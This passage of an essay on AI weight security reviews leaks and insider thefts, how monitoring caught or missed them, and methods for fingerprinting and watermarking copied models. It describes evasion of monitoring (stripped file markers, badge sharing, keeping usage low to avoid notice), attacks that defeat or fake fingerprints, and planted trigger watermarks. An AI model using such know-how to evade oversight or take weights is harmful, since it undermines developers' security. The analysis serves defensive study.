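Anthropic is more modest about who its defences can stop. Its 2025 announcement describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, and says the company still has to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Offensive hacking by AI has since become a larger concern for Anthropic. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds that AI hacking drove more changes to the risk report than any other subject, including changes to the appendices on monitoring and weight security.

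The same risk report gives a reason to be careful with any list of controls. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, The Next Web reports, the filters didn't run on the platforms where outside workers rated the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms during those eleven months. Anthropic announced its limits on outgoing traffic together with the filters, and outsiders can't check whether the limits have a similar gap.

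## Known leaks and insider thefts, and how each came to light

Public information shows how at least nine AI leaks and thefts since 2022 were discovered. Three involved weights, and in all three the files appeared on the internet. The other six involved source code, chip designs, internal discussions, unspecified trade secrets or the unauthorised use of a restricted model.

### Three models that appeared online

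On October 6, 2022, an unidentified hacker broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-written fiction and AI-generated images, and stole the weights of its image models and much of its source code. People were soon sharing the files through a link on the message board 4chan. The company confirmed the breach on October 7, so soon after the leak that it's hard to say whether staff noticed the break-in themselves or heard about it from people downloading the models. GitHub (2022) added a takedown notice from NovelAI to its public archive on November 30, nearly eight weeks after the breach, so the company was presumably still trying to have copies removed.

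The NovelAI incident was a theft of weights by any ordinary definition, but Bengio and colleagues said they knew of no confirmed case. They may have had only the leading developers in mind. NovelAI was a small company that had built its image models by further training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the files on 4chan. Nobody has publicly identified who did it, although the obvious suspects are the people Meta had approved. Outsiders noticed the leak first, and they easily recognised the model because the person who posted the files had named it. One user proposed adding the download link to Meta's own GitHub page.

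A leak from the French company Mistral was harder to recognise. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu" to Hugging Face without explaining its origin. People who tried it noticed that it answered much like Mistral's models. Within days, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. Mensch didn't say when the employee had taken the copy, so it could have been outside Mistral's control for days or months before anyone noticed.

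Meta and Mistral had both given the weights to someone else before they leaked. Their access logs would have shown an approved transfer, and could at best have provided a list of suspects. If the people responsible had kept the files on a private machine, it's hard to see what would have alerted either company.

### The Google engineer who gave a talk in Beijing

In the best-documented insider case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took confidential material about the computers on which the company trains its AI, but no weights. The material included the designs of Google's custom chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) accused him of uploading more than 500 confidential files. By the time of the trial, according to The Wire China, prosecutors put the total at more than 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages.

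Ding uploaded files to a personal account for about a year, starting on May 21, 2022. That same month, he spoke to the chairman of a Chinese start-up that soon offered him a job as chief technology officer. Google's monitoring software missed the uploads, partly because his way of copying documents removed details that would have marked them as Google's. The volume of records also made the uploads harder to spot. Google's security staff testified that the software tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. If that rate held throughout the year, Ding's uploads made up fewer than one in a million logged events.

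Google nearly caught Ding without help in early December 2023, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. An investigator questioned him by video on December 8, while he was in China. Ding said he had no plans to leave Google and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. The investigator closed the case without learning of the earlier uploads. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake with the June 2026 alert, when they traced suspicious activity to its source and then let it continue.

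Two weeks before that call, Ding had presented his own company to investors at an event in Beijing and told them he could replicate and improve Google's computing platform. The start-up programme that hosted the event published a summary of his pitch the next day. An unidentified person told Google about it in the last days of December. Security staff suspended Ding's access within about an hour, searched his network history and found the uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier.

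They also checked the cameras at the entrance to his building and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge on days when he was in China. According to the indictment, Google had a system to detect this by comparing where an employee badged in with where the employee's computer connected from, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch. By then Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, 2024. FBI agents searched his house on January 6.

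A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described this as the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

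The trade-secret convictions stood, and on September 1 Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The usual range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

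In the August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Both descriptions have some support, since Ding kept copying for a year and then advertised his knowledge of Google's systems to a room full of investors.

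Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, so no stolen design turned up in a rival's product to alert Google. His own sales pitch exposed him. Without it, Google might still have checked his records when he resigned, or it might instead have relied on the inquiry it had closed less than three weeks before.

Ding's 19 months can't be applied directly to weights, because documents are much smaller. Even at a generous megabyte a page, 14,000 pages would come to 14 gigabytes, or half a percent of the 2.8-terabyte model in the earlier example. A cap on outgoing traffic that would delay the theft of that model by weeks would barely slow a theft the size of Ding's.

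### What xAI says it found in its logs

xAI's account of an alleged insider theft makes ordinary security look much better. According to the company's *Complaint* (2025), Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, on July 25, 2025 copied trade secrets from his work laptop to storage he controlled. That day he also received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

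xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11, during a routine review of logs from its security software, as Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reports. That was 17 days after the alleged copying and eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI. The company also accuses him of deleting logs and renaming files to hide what he had done. If so, he failed to remove the records that mattered. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* dates his alleged handwritten admission to meetings on August 14 and 15, which he attended with a criminal defence lawyer.

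Li denies wrongdoing, and xAI's case against him is separate from its case against OpenAI. According to *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, a post on the law firm Beck Reed Riden's blog, a court granted a temporary restraining order against Li after finding that xAI was likely to succeed. The court made that preliminary finding before a trial.

In its suit against OpenAI, xAI claimed that OpenAI had targeted Li and a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, to get xAI's source code (Bloomberg Government, *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit*, 2025). A judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 and barred xAI from filing it again. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so (MyJoyOnline, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI says Li never worked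 there.

The complaint counts model weights among xAI's trade secrets, but it accuses Li of taking "cutting-edge AI technologies", which could mean code, methods or plans. A work laptop is also an unlikely place to keep the weights of a frontier model. The case is better evidence of how quickly a company can notice an employee copying files than of weight theft.

### Break-ins that companies kept quiet

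A developer can know about a theft long before the public does. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker hadn't taken any information about customers or partners. They also didn't call the FBI, since they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

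The New York Times reported the OpenAI breach in July 2024, about fifteen months after staff learned of it. Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, had alluded to it on a podcast not long before. The newspaper reported that the hacker hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so the theft involved discussions, not weights. Outsiders have had no way to check the company's belief that the hacker acted alone.

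Suno, which makes an AI music generator, also learned of a theft before its customers did. A hacker took some of its source code, which Suno says was mostly outdated. Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* quotes the company as saying it identified a "limited security incident" in November 2025 and investigated immediately. The public learned of it in 2026 from the news site 404 Media. The hacker also claims to have accessed information on hundreds of thousands of customers, including payment records, which Suno disputes. According to the music site Nialler9, Suno never notified its users.

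OpenAI and Suno both had a reason to think disclosure was unnecessary, and both had something to lose by disclosing. OpenAI would have had to explain how a hacker got in, and the Suno code reportedly showed how the company had collected millions of songs for training. A company that lost its weights would have even more to explain, so the lack of a public announcement is poor evidence that a developer doesn't know of a theft.

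### Anthropic's troubles in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) puts the leak at 500,000 lines. Futurism's *Rules For Thee* reports that a new version of the tool went out with a file that showed where the source code was stored. Outsiders found the file, downloaded the code and posted it on GitHub.

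Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations of its leaked coding tool's code taken down, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. By then a programmer had used AI to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and that version stayed online. No one stole the code, and there was no intrusion for a security system to detect. The same mistake could hardly release a model's weights, because customers would notice if a programming tool took terabytes to download.

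A week after the code leak, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave only selected partners access. A small group from a private chat channel started using it the same day. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had credentials that helped the group get in, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which cites Bloomberg. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

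The dates and the contractor's role suggest that this was the incident Anthropic received an outside tip about in April. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group's members gave the model only simple jobs, such as building websites, to avoid attention. Because they were using the model on Anthropic's servers and didn't have its weights, Anthropic could shut them out once it knew about them.

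The group also relied on information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Tom's Hardware reports that hackers allegedly took about 4 terabytes from Mercor, more than the 2.8-terabyte model in the earlier example. Mercor may have had no limits on outgoing traffic comparable to Anthropic's, but if the figure is right, thieves have managed to take that much data from an AI company's supplier.

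### How somebody found out

The table groups the nine cases by discovery channel, meaning how somebody first learned of the loss or, where the company kept quiet, how the public learned of it.

| Discovery channel | Cases | Number | What got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files appeared in public | NovelAI, LLaMA, miqu, Claude Code | 4 | Weights in the first three, with code as well at NovelAI; code alone for Claude Code |
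| Tip from an outsider | Ding, Mythos | 2 | Designs and software documents; use of a model |
| The company's own log review | Li | 1 | Unspecified trade secrets (alleged) |
| The company knew, and the press told the public | OpenAI's forum, Suno | 2 | Discussions; code |

All three weight cases are in the first row. They became known because the person who took or received the weights wanted other people to have them, or at least didn't mind. A thief who wanted the model for private use would have no reason to share it. These cases therefore provide almost no evidence about how many such thieves there have been, or how long one could go unnoticed.

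The two tips have a similar weakness, because both depended on people talking, which an intelligence service would try hard to prevent. Ding gave a public talk, and somebody who knew about the Mythos group spoke to a reporter. The table also has too few cases for its proportions to mean much. Its single entry for log reviews doesn't show that developers' records catch one theft in nine.

The table may well make ordinary controls look worse than they are. A company that catches an employee copying files can recover the files, dismiss the employee and tell nobody. In Google's first inquiry into Ding, staff noticed only 66 files. Had he taken no others, his signed statement would have ended the matter, and the case would probably never have become public. Thefts that security staff stop early are probably missing from the table because they, too, never became public.

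Li's case supports this view, if xAI's account is accurate. He was an experienced engineer who allegedly tried to cover his tracks, and a routine check still found him in less than three weeks. Anthropic's monitoring had a partial success in October 2026, when researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to get into some of the company's internal systems in under 12 hours. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral told the company about it. Anthropic shut off the access the same day and says the researchers didn't reach source code or weights. The only evidence for the early detection is Anthropic's statement, and the monitoring may have missed much of the activity.

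Log reviews can also catch only thefts that pass through a computer the company monitors. The recorder allegedly hidden in an OpenAI conference room would have left no entry in a file-transfer log. In this respect, a developer is more likely to notice the theft of its weights than the theft of its training recipe, which can be overheard.

A company's options after a log review depend on where the thief is. Li lived in Mountain View, California, and xAI confronted and sued him within weeks. If Google had taken ten more days to hear about Ding's talk, he would have been in Beijing. Google's logs would still have shown what he took, but the FBI could not have searched his devices there.

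## How fingerprints and watermarks identify a copied model

People guessed from the leaked "miqu" model's answers that it came from Mistral, but similar answers alone wouldn't be enough to prove copying if a model's new owner denied it. The developer would need a test that distinguishes copies from independently trained models.

A developer can test whether another model was copied from its own by comparing the two models' fingerprints. Some fingerprints arise naturally in training, while others are watermarks, hidden marks that a developer puts into a model's weights or outputs. A developer has to add a watermark before the theft, but it can measure a natural fingerprint years later.

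The methods also need different kinds of access to the suspect model. A tester with white-box access can inspect the model's weights or the numbers that pass between its layers while it runs. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs.

### Identification as a hypothesis test

The tester begins by assuming that the two models are unrelated, measures how similar they are, and rejects the assumption only if unrelated models would rarely be that similar. The test may flag an independent model as a copy (a false positive) or miss a real copy. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more copies.

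To set the threshold, the tester has to know how alike unrelated models usually are. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple method. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect, the developer's model and several control models that the suspect doesn't derive from, then counts how often the suspect's outputs match each of the others'. The test points to copying only if the suspect agrees with the developer's model significantly more often than with any of the controls. Without the controls, a tester could mistake common knowledge for copying, since any competent model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

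### Comparing the weights

If the suspect's weights are available, the tester can compare them with the original model's. Matching them number by number is unreliable, because someone can rearrange a model's weights without changing its answers. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) avoids this problem by calculating quantities that stay the same when the weights are rearranged.

They start from the attention layers, which determine how much each earlier word influences the processing of the current one. Each layer has a grid of numbers, or matrix, called the query matrix (Q) and another called the key matrix (K). The method multiplies them in two ways:

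A = Q Kᵀ and B = Qᵀ K

The small T means that rows and columns are swapped. The method takes the singular values of A, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along its main directions, and the eigenvalues of B, a related set of stretching factors. Rearranging the model changes Q and K but not these values.

Zhang and colleagues keep the 256 largest values of each kind from each of the first eight layers, 4,096 numbers in all. They scale each set of 256 to the same overall length, then add up the gaps between the suspect model's numbers and the corresponding numbers from the developer's model. A total below 24 counts as a match.

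A lower-precision copy of the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 was 0.02 away from the original, and the chat version was 0.8 away. CodeLlama, which was trained on another 500 billion tokens, was 12.7 away. A version of Llama 2 that researchers had pruned, or cut down, to 1.3 billion parameters was 23.3 away, just inside the threshold. The nearest unrelated model was 34.5 away.

On LeafBench, a benchmark of 65 models descended from seven base models, SELF was right 99.6% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of 24 partly for giving the best accuracy on LeafBench. The choice can't have helped much, though, since accuracy stayed above 99% for every threshold from 22 to 26. The main failure was a model with only a small amount of another model's weights mixed in.

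A simpler method from October 2026 shows how much the choice of test models can matter. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a different matrix from each layer and measures how evenly its stretching is spread over its main directions. The measure is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is direction i's share of the stretching. It equals 100 if 100 directions share the stretching equally, and 1 if a single direction does all of it. Averaging the results over eight groups of neighbouring layers reduces the whole model to eight numbers. Two models are then compared by how closely their numbers correlate.

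The method made no mistakes on 29 pairs of models. Every related pair scored at least 0.91, and no unrelated pair scored above 0.23. On a larger set of 120 pairs, with a threshold of 0.9, it caught 27 of the 30 related pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of the 90 unrelated ones. Eight numbers may be too few to distinguish many models. The fingerprint was also vulnerable to tampering, which in one experiment lowered a related pair's score to 0.65 and raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 12%.

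### Comparing what happens inside the model

A tester who has the suspect model's weights can also run it and record its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes a text. REEF, a method published in 2025, feeds the same texts to the suspect and the original and measures how similar their activations are at one layer. It treats a similarity score below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated.

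*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested REEF on 672 pairs of unrelated models, and REEF flagged all of them as related. This was partly because its formula gives high scores when there are few texts and thousands of activations for each. Two sets of random numbers scored 0.976. A correction reduced this to 0.001, but seven independently trained models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. When Tang and colleagues replaced the models' weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so training had evidently made the models more alike.

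Other researchers got very different results from REEF. On the same set of questions, Zhang and colleagues found scores of about 0.2 for unrelated models, while Tang and colleagues found scores of about 0.7. On a different set, Zhang and colleagues' scores rose as high as 0.68. The two teams compared mostly different models, but that seems a weak explanation for such a large gap.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) even reports a perfect result for REEF, but on the easier task of picking the closest of six model families. A method that gives every model too high a score can still rank the right family first. But a developer testing a suspect model has to consider that it may come from none of the families on the developer's list.

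Xu and Sheng's own method is also white-box, despite the paper's title. It compares a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests to detect how its developer trained it to refuse. In their main test, it matched all 76 derived models to the right family. In a separate comparison, a pruned model scored only about 0.3 against its relatives, and two models with broken safety training scored about 0.5, although unrelated models scored below 0.1. Sensitivity to broken safety training is a weakness in a test for stolen models, because removing the refusals may be the first thing a thief does.

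Tang and colleagues' alternative to REEF, called TrFP, follows how the activations change from one layer to the next. The tester feeds both models 200 texts that the developer keeps secret. If hₗ stands for the activations after layer l, and |h| for their overall size, the method records three numbers for each text at each layer:

- how much the next layer changes the activations, relative to their size: |hₗ₊₁ − hₗ| / |hₗ|
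- how much this differs from the change at the layer before
- how far the activations have moved from their starting point: |hₗ₊₁ − h₀|

It then subtracts the average over all 200 texts to find how each text differs from a typical one, and compares these differences at matching depths in the two models. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as a match.

In a test with 56 models from seven families, TrFP made no errors on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. Scores averaged 0.89 for related pairs and 0.25 for unrelated ones. TrFP still recognised models after pruning and after up to 700 billion tokens of further training. Its lowest scores for related models, about 0.8, were for a model made by merging the weights of several others.

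Tang and colleagues also retrained two models to escape the test. The scores fell almost to −1 on texts the simulated attacker had chosen, but stayed above 0.5 on the developer's secret texts. The strongest attacks badly damaged the models. Tang and colleagues say stronger attacks need further study.

A method that flags none of 672 unrelated pairs could still have a false-positive rate above zero. If it wrongly flagged 0.3% of unrelated pairs, it would still make no mistakes in 672 independent comparisons about 13% of the time. The actual comparisons weren't independent, because the same seven families kept reappearing.

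### Planted triggers

If a thief sells access to a stolen model but keeps the weights private, a tester can examine only the model's answers. Banerjee's secret passphrase is designed for this situation. Working schemes use several such triggers, each paired with a fixed response, because a single odd answer could be a coincidence. The developer sends all the triggers to the suspect model and counts how many responses match.

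Suppose an unrelated model gives the expected response to any one trigger with probability p, and that each trigger is independent of the rest. The chance of at least k matches in n triggers is then

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, adding up the terms from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers out of n. With ten triggers and a p of 1%, an unrelated model has a 9.6% chance of at least one match, so one match proves little. The chance of at least two is 0.43%, and the chance of at least three is about 1 in 8,800.

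The answer depends heavily on p, which the developer can only estimate by trying the triggers on unrelated models. *ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, made a model forget its usual answers to 100 questions that it had answered confidently, so a match means that the suspect fails to give the usual answer. All 100 marks worked at first. After heavy further training, the model had recovered most of the answers, and only 18% or 23% of the marks still worked, depending on the measure.

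Eighteen matches out of 100 may still be enough to identify a copy. If an unrelated model fails each question 1% of the time, the chance of 18 or more failures is less than one in a quadrillion. If it fails 10% of the time, the chance is about 1%. Xu and colleagues set their thresholds so that the unrelated models they tried produced almost no false matches. But a weaker model might fail the questions because it doesn't know the answers. A model that misses one obscure fact may well miss others, and the formula would then understate the chance of a coincidence because it treats each failure as independent.

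Triggers with fixed responses can also wear off. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) planted two older sets of triggers in three models, then trained the models further on ordinary instructions and conversations. One set stopped working entirely in two of the models, while between 12.5% and 87.5% of it survived in the third. No more than 10% of the other set survived in any model. Similar schemes did better in Xu and Sheng's tests, succeeding 52% and 58% of the time on 48 derived models. How quickly triggers fade evidently depends on what the new owner does to the model.

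KinGuard replaces the triggers with more than 300 invented stories about two families. The tester gives the suspect model the first half of a story and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the real second half, then repeats this with texts the developer never planted. The score is the chance that a planted story gets a closer match than one of the other texts. Freshly marked models scored 100%, and an unmarked model scored 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

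After further training, the marked models scored between 62% and 100%. A set of triggers that has stopped working scores 0%, but a model that has completely forgotten the stories still scores about 50%. A score of 62% is therefore only weak evidence that the mark is still there, and not a great improvement on the triggers that had fallen to 0%. But the stories were better hidden. A search for planted responses exposed one of the older schemes every time and the other one half the time, but it never exposed the stories.

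Some watermarks are added by the software that runs a model. The software can favour words from a secret list, so that a tester who knows the list finds unusually many of them in the text. Zhang and colleagues note that these schemes leave the weights unchanged, so they wouldn't help to identify a stolen copy that runs on different software.

### Statistical tests on ordinary outputs

A developer that planted nothing in its model can still compare the model's ordinary outputs with those of a suspected copy. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) does this with 250 unfinished texts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is". For each text, it lists the 20 tokens that each model ranks as most likely to come next. It divides the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one, then averages the result over all 250 texts.

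The main version of TokenPrint takes the lists from activations near the end of the model, so it isn't a black-box test. Wu and colleagues also tried taking them from the final output, which worked slightly better. With only the top five output tokens, the test scored a pair of models from the same lineage higher than a pair from different lineages 87% of the time. The tester still needs a ranked list of candidate tokens, which a service that returns only finished text doesn't provide.

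The results, from 32 models, show that similarity alone does not prove copying. Pairs that shared training data but no weights had an average overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for pairs in which one model was derived from the other and 0.22 for pairs with no known connection. A model trained separately on the same data could therefore score higher than a real copy. The first two averages come from just three pairs each, but Wu and colleagues found the shared-data effect again in models from other organisations.

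TokenPrint also often failed to identify a model's exact parent. DeepSeek had built five models by further training Qwen and Llama models. Given 33 candidates for each, TokenPrint ranked the true parent first only once and second the other four times. Wu and colleagues recommend using it to narrow down the candidates, but not as proof on its own.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a way round the problem of shared data. Developers commonly shuffle their training examples into a random order, and models tend to memorise later examples better than earlier ones. The tester estimates the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of the developer's training examples, and checks whether these probabilities correlate with the examples' places in the order. An independent model may have learned from the same documents, but its developer wouldn't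 have shuffled them the same way. Any correlation would then be a coincidence, and the tester can calculate exactly how unlikely it is.

The test covered more than 40 models that people had fine-tuned, or trained further, from two families of open models. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. The original models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to much larger ones. The test also works only if the developer kept a record of the order.

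*Stemma* (2026) needs only the suspect model's written replies, so it would suit an ordinary chat service. However, it assumes that whoever runs the model hasn't adapted it or the service to detect or filter the test questions. That might be true of a company that had merely ignored a licence, but a thief who expected a test would have good reason to make such changes.

### What happens with a thousand suspects

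Even a small error rate becomes a problem when a developer tests many models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, testing 1,000 unrelated models gives about 10 false matches. On LeafBench, SELF identified 97.9% of related models at that rate. If the developer tested one real copy along with those 1,000 models, SELF would probably flag it, but it would also flag about 10 unrelated models.

In this example, a match is about 98 times as likely if the model is a copy as it is if the model isn't. If the developer already had good reason to think there was a 50% chance that a particular model was a copy, a match would raise the probability to about 99%. If the developer had just picked the model from the list of about 1,000, a match would raise the probability only to about 9%.

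The false-positive rate on He and colleagues' larger set was 4.4%, which would give about 44 false matches per 1,000 unrelated models. They acknowledge that they haven't studied how often fingerprints would collide in a large collection. A second test can rule out many false matches if it tends to be wrong about different models. Two independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, would both flag only 1 in 10,000 unrelated models, but two tests that react to shared training data would often be wrong about the same model.

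A dishonest accuser can also fake a match. Zhang and colleagues searched for an input that would make two unrelated models, Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, look alike under an older fingerprinting method. They raised the similarity from 28% to 95% without altering either model. An accusation is more convincing if the accuser commits to the inputs and the threshold before seeing the suspect model, and a neutral party runs the test.

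Nearly all these figures come from the people who designed the methods, and some of those people worked on more than one. Hanzhou Wu co-authored both TrFP and the method from He and colleagues, and Zhenhua Xu is the first author of both KinGuard and ForgetMark. They also tested public models, nearly all with 70 billion parameters or fewer, whose makers mostly had no reason to hide the models' origins. Such models are much easier to identify than a frontier model held by a capable thief would be.

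### A hidden copy is never tested

The methods available to a developer depend on what the thief does with the copy.

| What the thief does | What the tester can examine | Methods that could work |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Weights, activations and outputs | All those that work from the model itself |
| Sells access and returns token probabilities | Replies and probabilities | Planted marks, the output version of TokenPrint, the training-order test |
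| Sells access and returns only text | Replies | Planted marks that show in replies, Stemma |
| Runs the model privately | Nothing | None |

White-box tests are the most reliable, but also the hardest to arrange when the suspect model isn't public. In the procedure Zhang and colleagues describe, the owner first identifies a suspect model, and a trusted third party then gets temporary access to the weights of both models. The owner must therefore already have a reason to suspect that particular model. A court might make a company in the same country hand over its weights, but it's hard to imagine a foreign intelligence service handing over its copy.

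Every method needs some access to the suspect model, and better accuracy can't remove that need. An informant inside a closed facility could perhaps type in ten short prompts and report the replies, but the developer or its government would first have to find the informant.

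## Public disputes over copied weights and how the evidence held up

Outsiders have used tests like these to argue that a developer built its model on somebody else's weights. Of four such disputes between 2024 and 2026, two ended in an admission, one ended because the evidence did not hold up, and one remains unresolved. In each case, the developer was accused of passing off a published model as its own work, or at least of not saying where it came from. The original models were all open-weight, so none of the disputes involved a break-in.

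### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

On May 29, 2024, a three-person team that included two Stanford students announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Chinese internet users noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company ModelBest, according to China Daily. The code was very similar, with some variable names changed. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) adds that the models shared a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, including special symbols that ModelBest had newly defined.

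None of this proved that the team had copied the weights, since anyone can take published code and train new weights for it. The better evidence was that Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of Chinese texts more than 2,000 years old. ModelBest's researchers had spent months scanning the slips and labelling each character by hand, and they hadn't released the data. On June 2, ModelBest confirmed that Llama3-V recognised the characters and made the same mistakes as its own model.

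The shared mistakes, like misprints repeated in a copied dictionary, are much stronger evidence than shared correct readings would have been. Nobody set a threshold or tested whether unrelated models made the same mistakes, and ModelBest was judging its own case. Even so, it's hard to think of an innocent way for the students' model to have learned from unpublished data.

Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that the team hid the model after people began asking questions. The two Stanford students apologised and admitted that "our architecture is very similar", according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. That admission explains only part of the evidence, because a shared architecture wouldn't let a model read ancient characters without training.

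### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On June 30, 2025, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller Alibaba model. The paper carries six names, but Zhang (2025), writing for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, described an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

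A developer can "upcycle" a small model into a larger one by copying its layers into a mixture of experts (the "MoE" in Pangu's name) and training the result further. A mixture of experts has many alternative blocks, only a few of which process each token.

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of this in the attention layers. They calculated the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of the numbers in each of four matrices per layer. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last gives one curve for each type of matrix. They then rescaled the curves and calculated the correlation between Pangu's and Qwen's, where 1 means that two curves have exactly the same shape. The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927.

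They set no fixed threshold but did compare other models. Most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9. They also checked some known descendants, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own smaller models, and found that the curves kept their shape.

This was a reasonable test of the claim, but the comparison group was narrow. Of the 13 models that Yoon and colleagues list alongside Pangu, nine belong to the Qwen series, three to the Llama family, and only one to neither. The curves are also short, with one point per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Smooth curves of a few dozen points can easily correlate by chance, which may be why even unrelated models scored well above zero.

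Researchers have since disagreed about how well the measure works. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, tried it on LeafBench and found that a related pair outscored an unrelated pair about 99.5% of the time. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tested it on other models and found that it "saturates at high values" even for models with independent origins. Both results could be right, because the LeafBench figure describes only how the measure ranks pairs. If every unrelated pair scored 0.90 and every related pair 0.95, the ranking would be perfect, but a score of 0.927 would fall between the two groups and wouldn't show whether the models were related.

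HonestAGI's other clue was a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on July 5 that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab said it had developed the model independently and trained it on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. Using that code would explain the copyright notice but not the correlation.

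Nobody has settled the matter. The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis had disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survived. In a February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin". A correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics is a good reason to suspect that Huawei started from Qwen, but it can't show what anybody knew. Yoon and colleagues went well beyond it when they wrote that the model's core contributors probably knew of the misconduct.

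### Solar Open and the missing baseline

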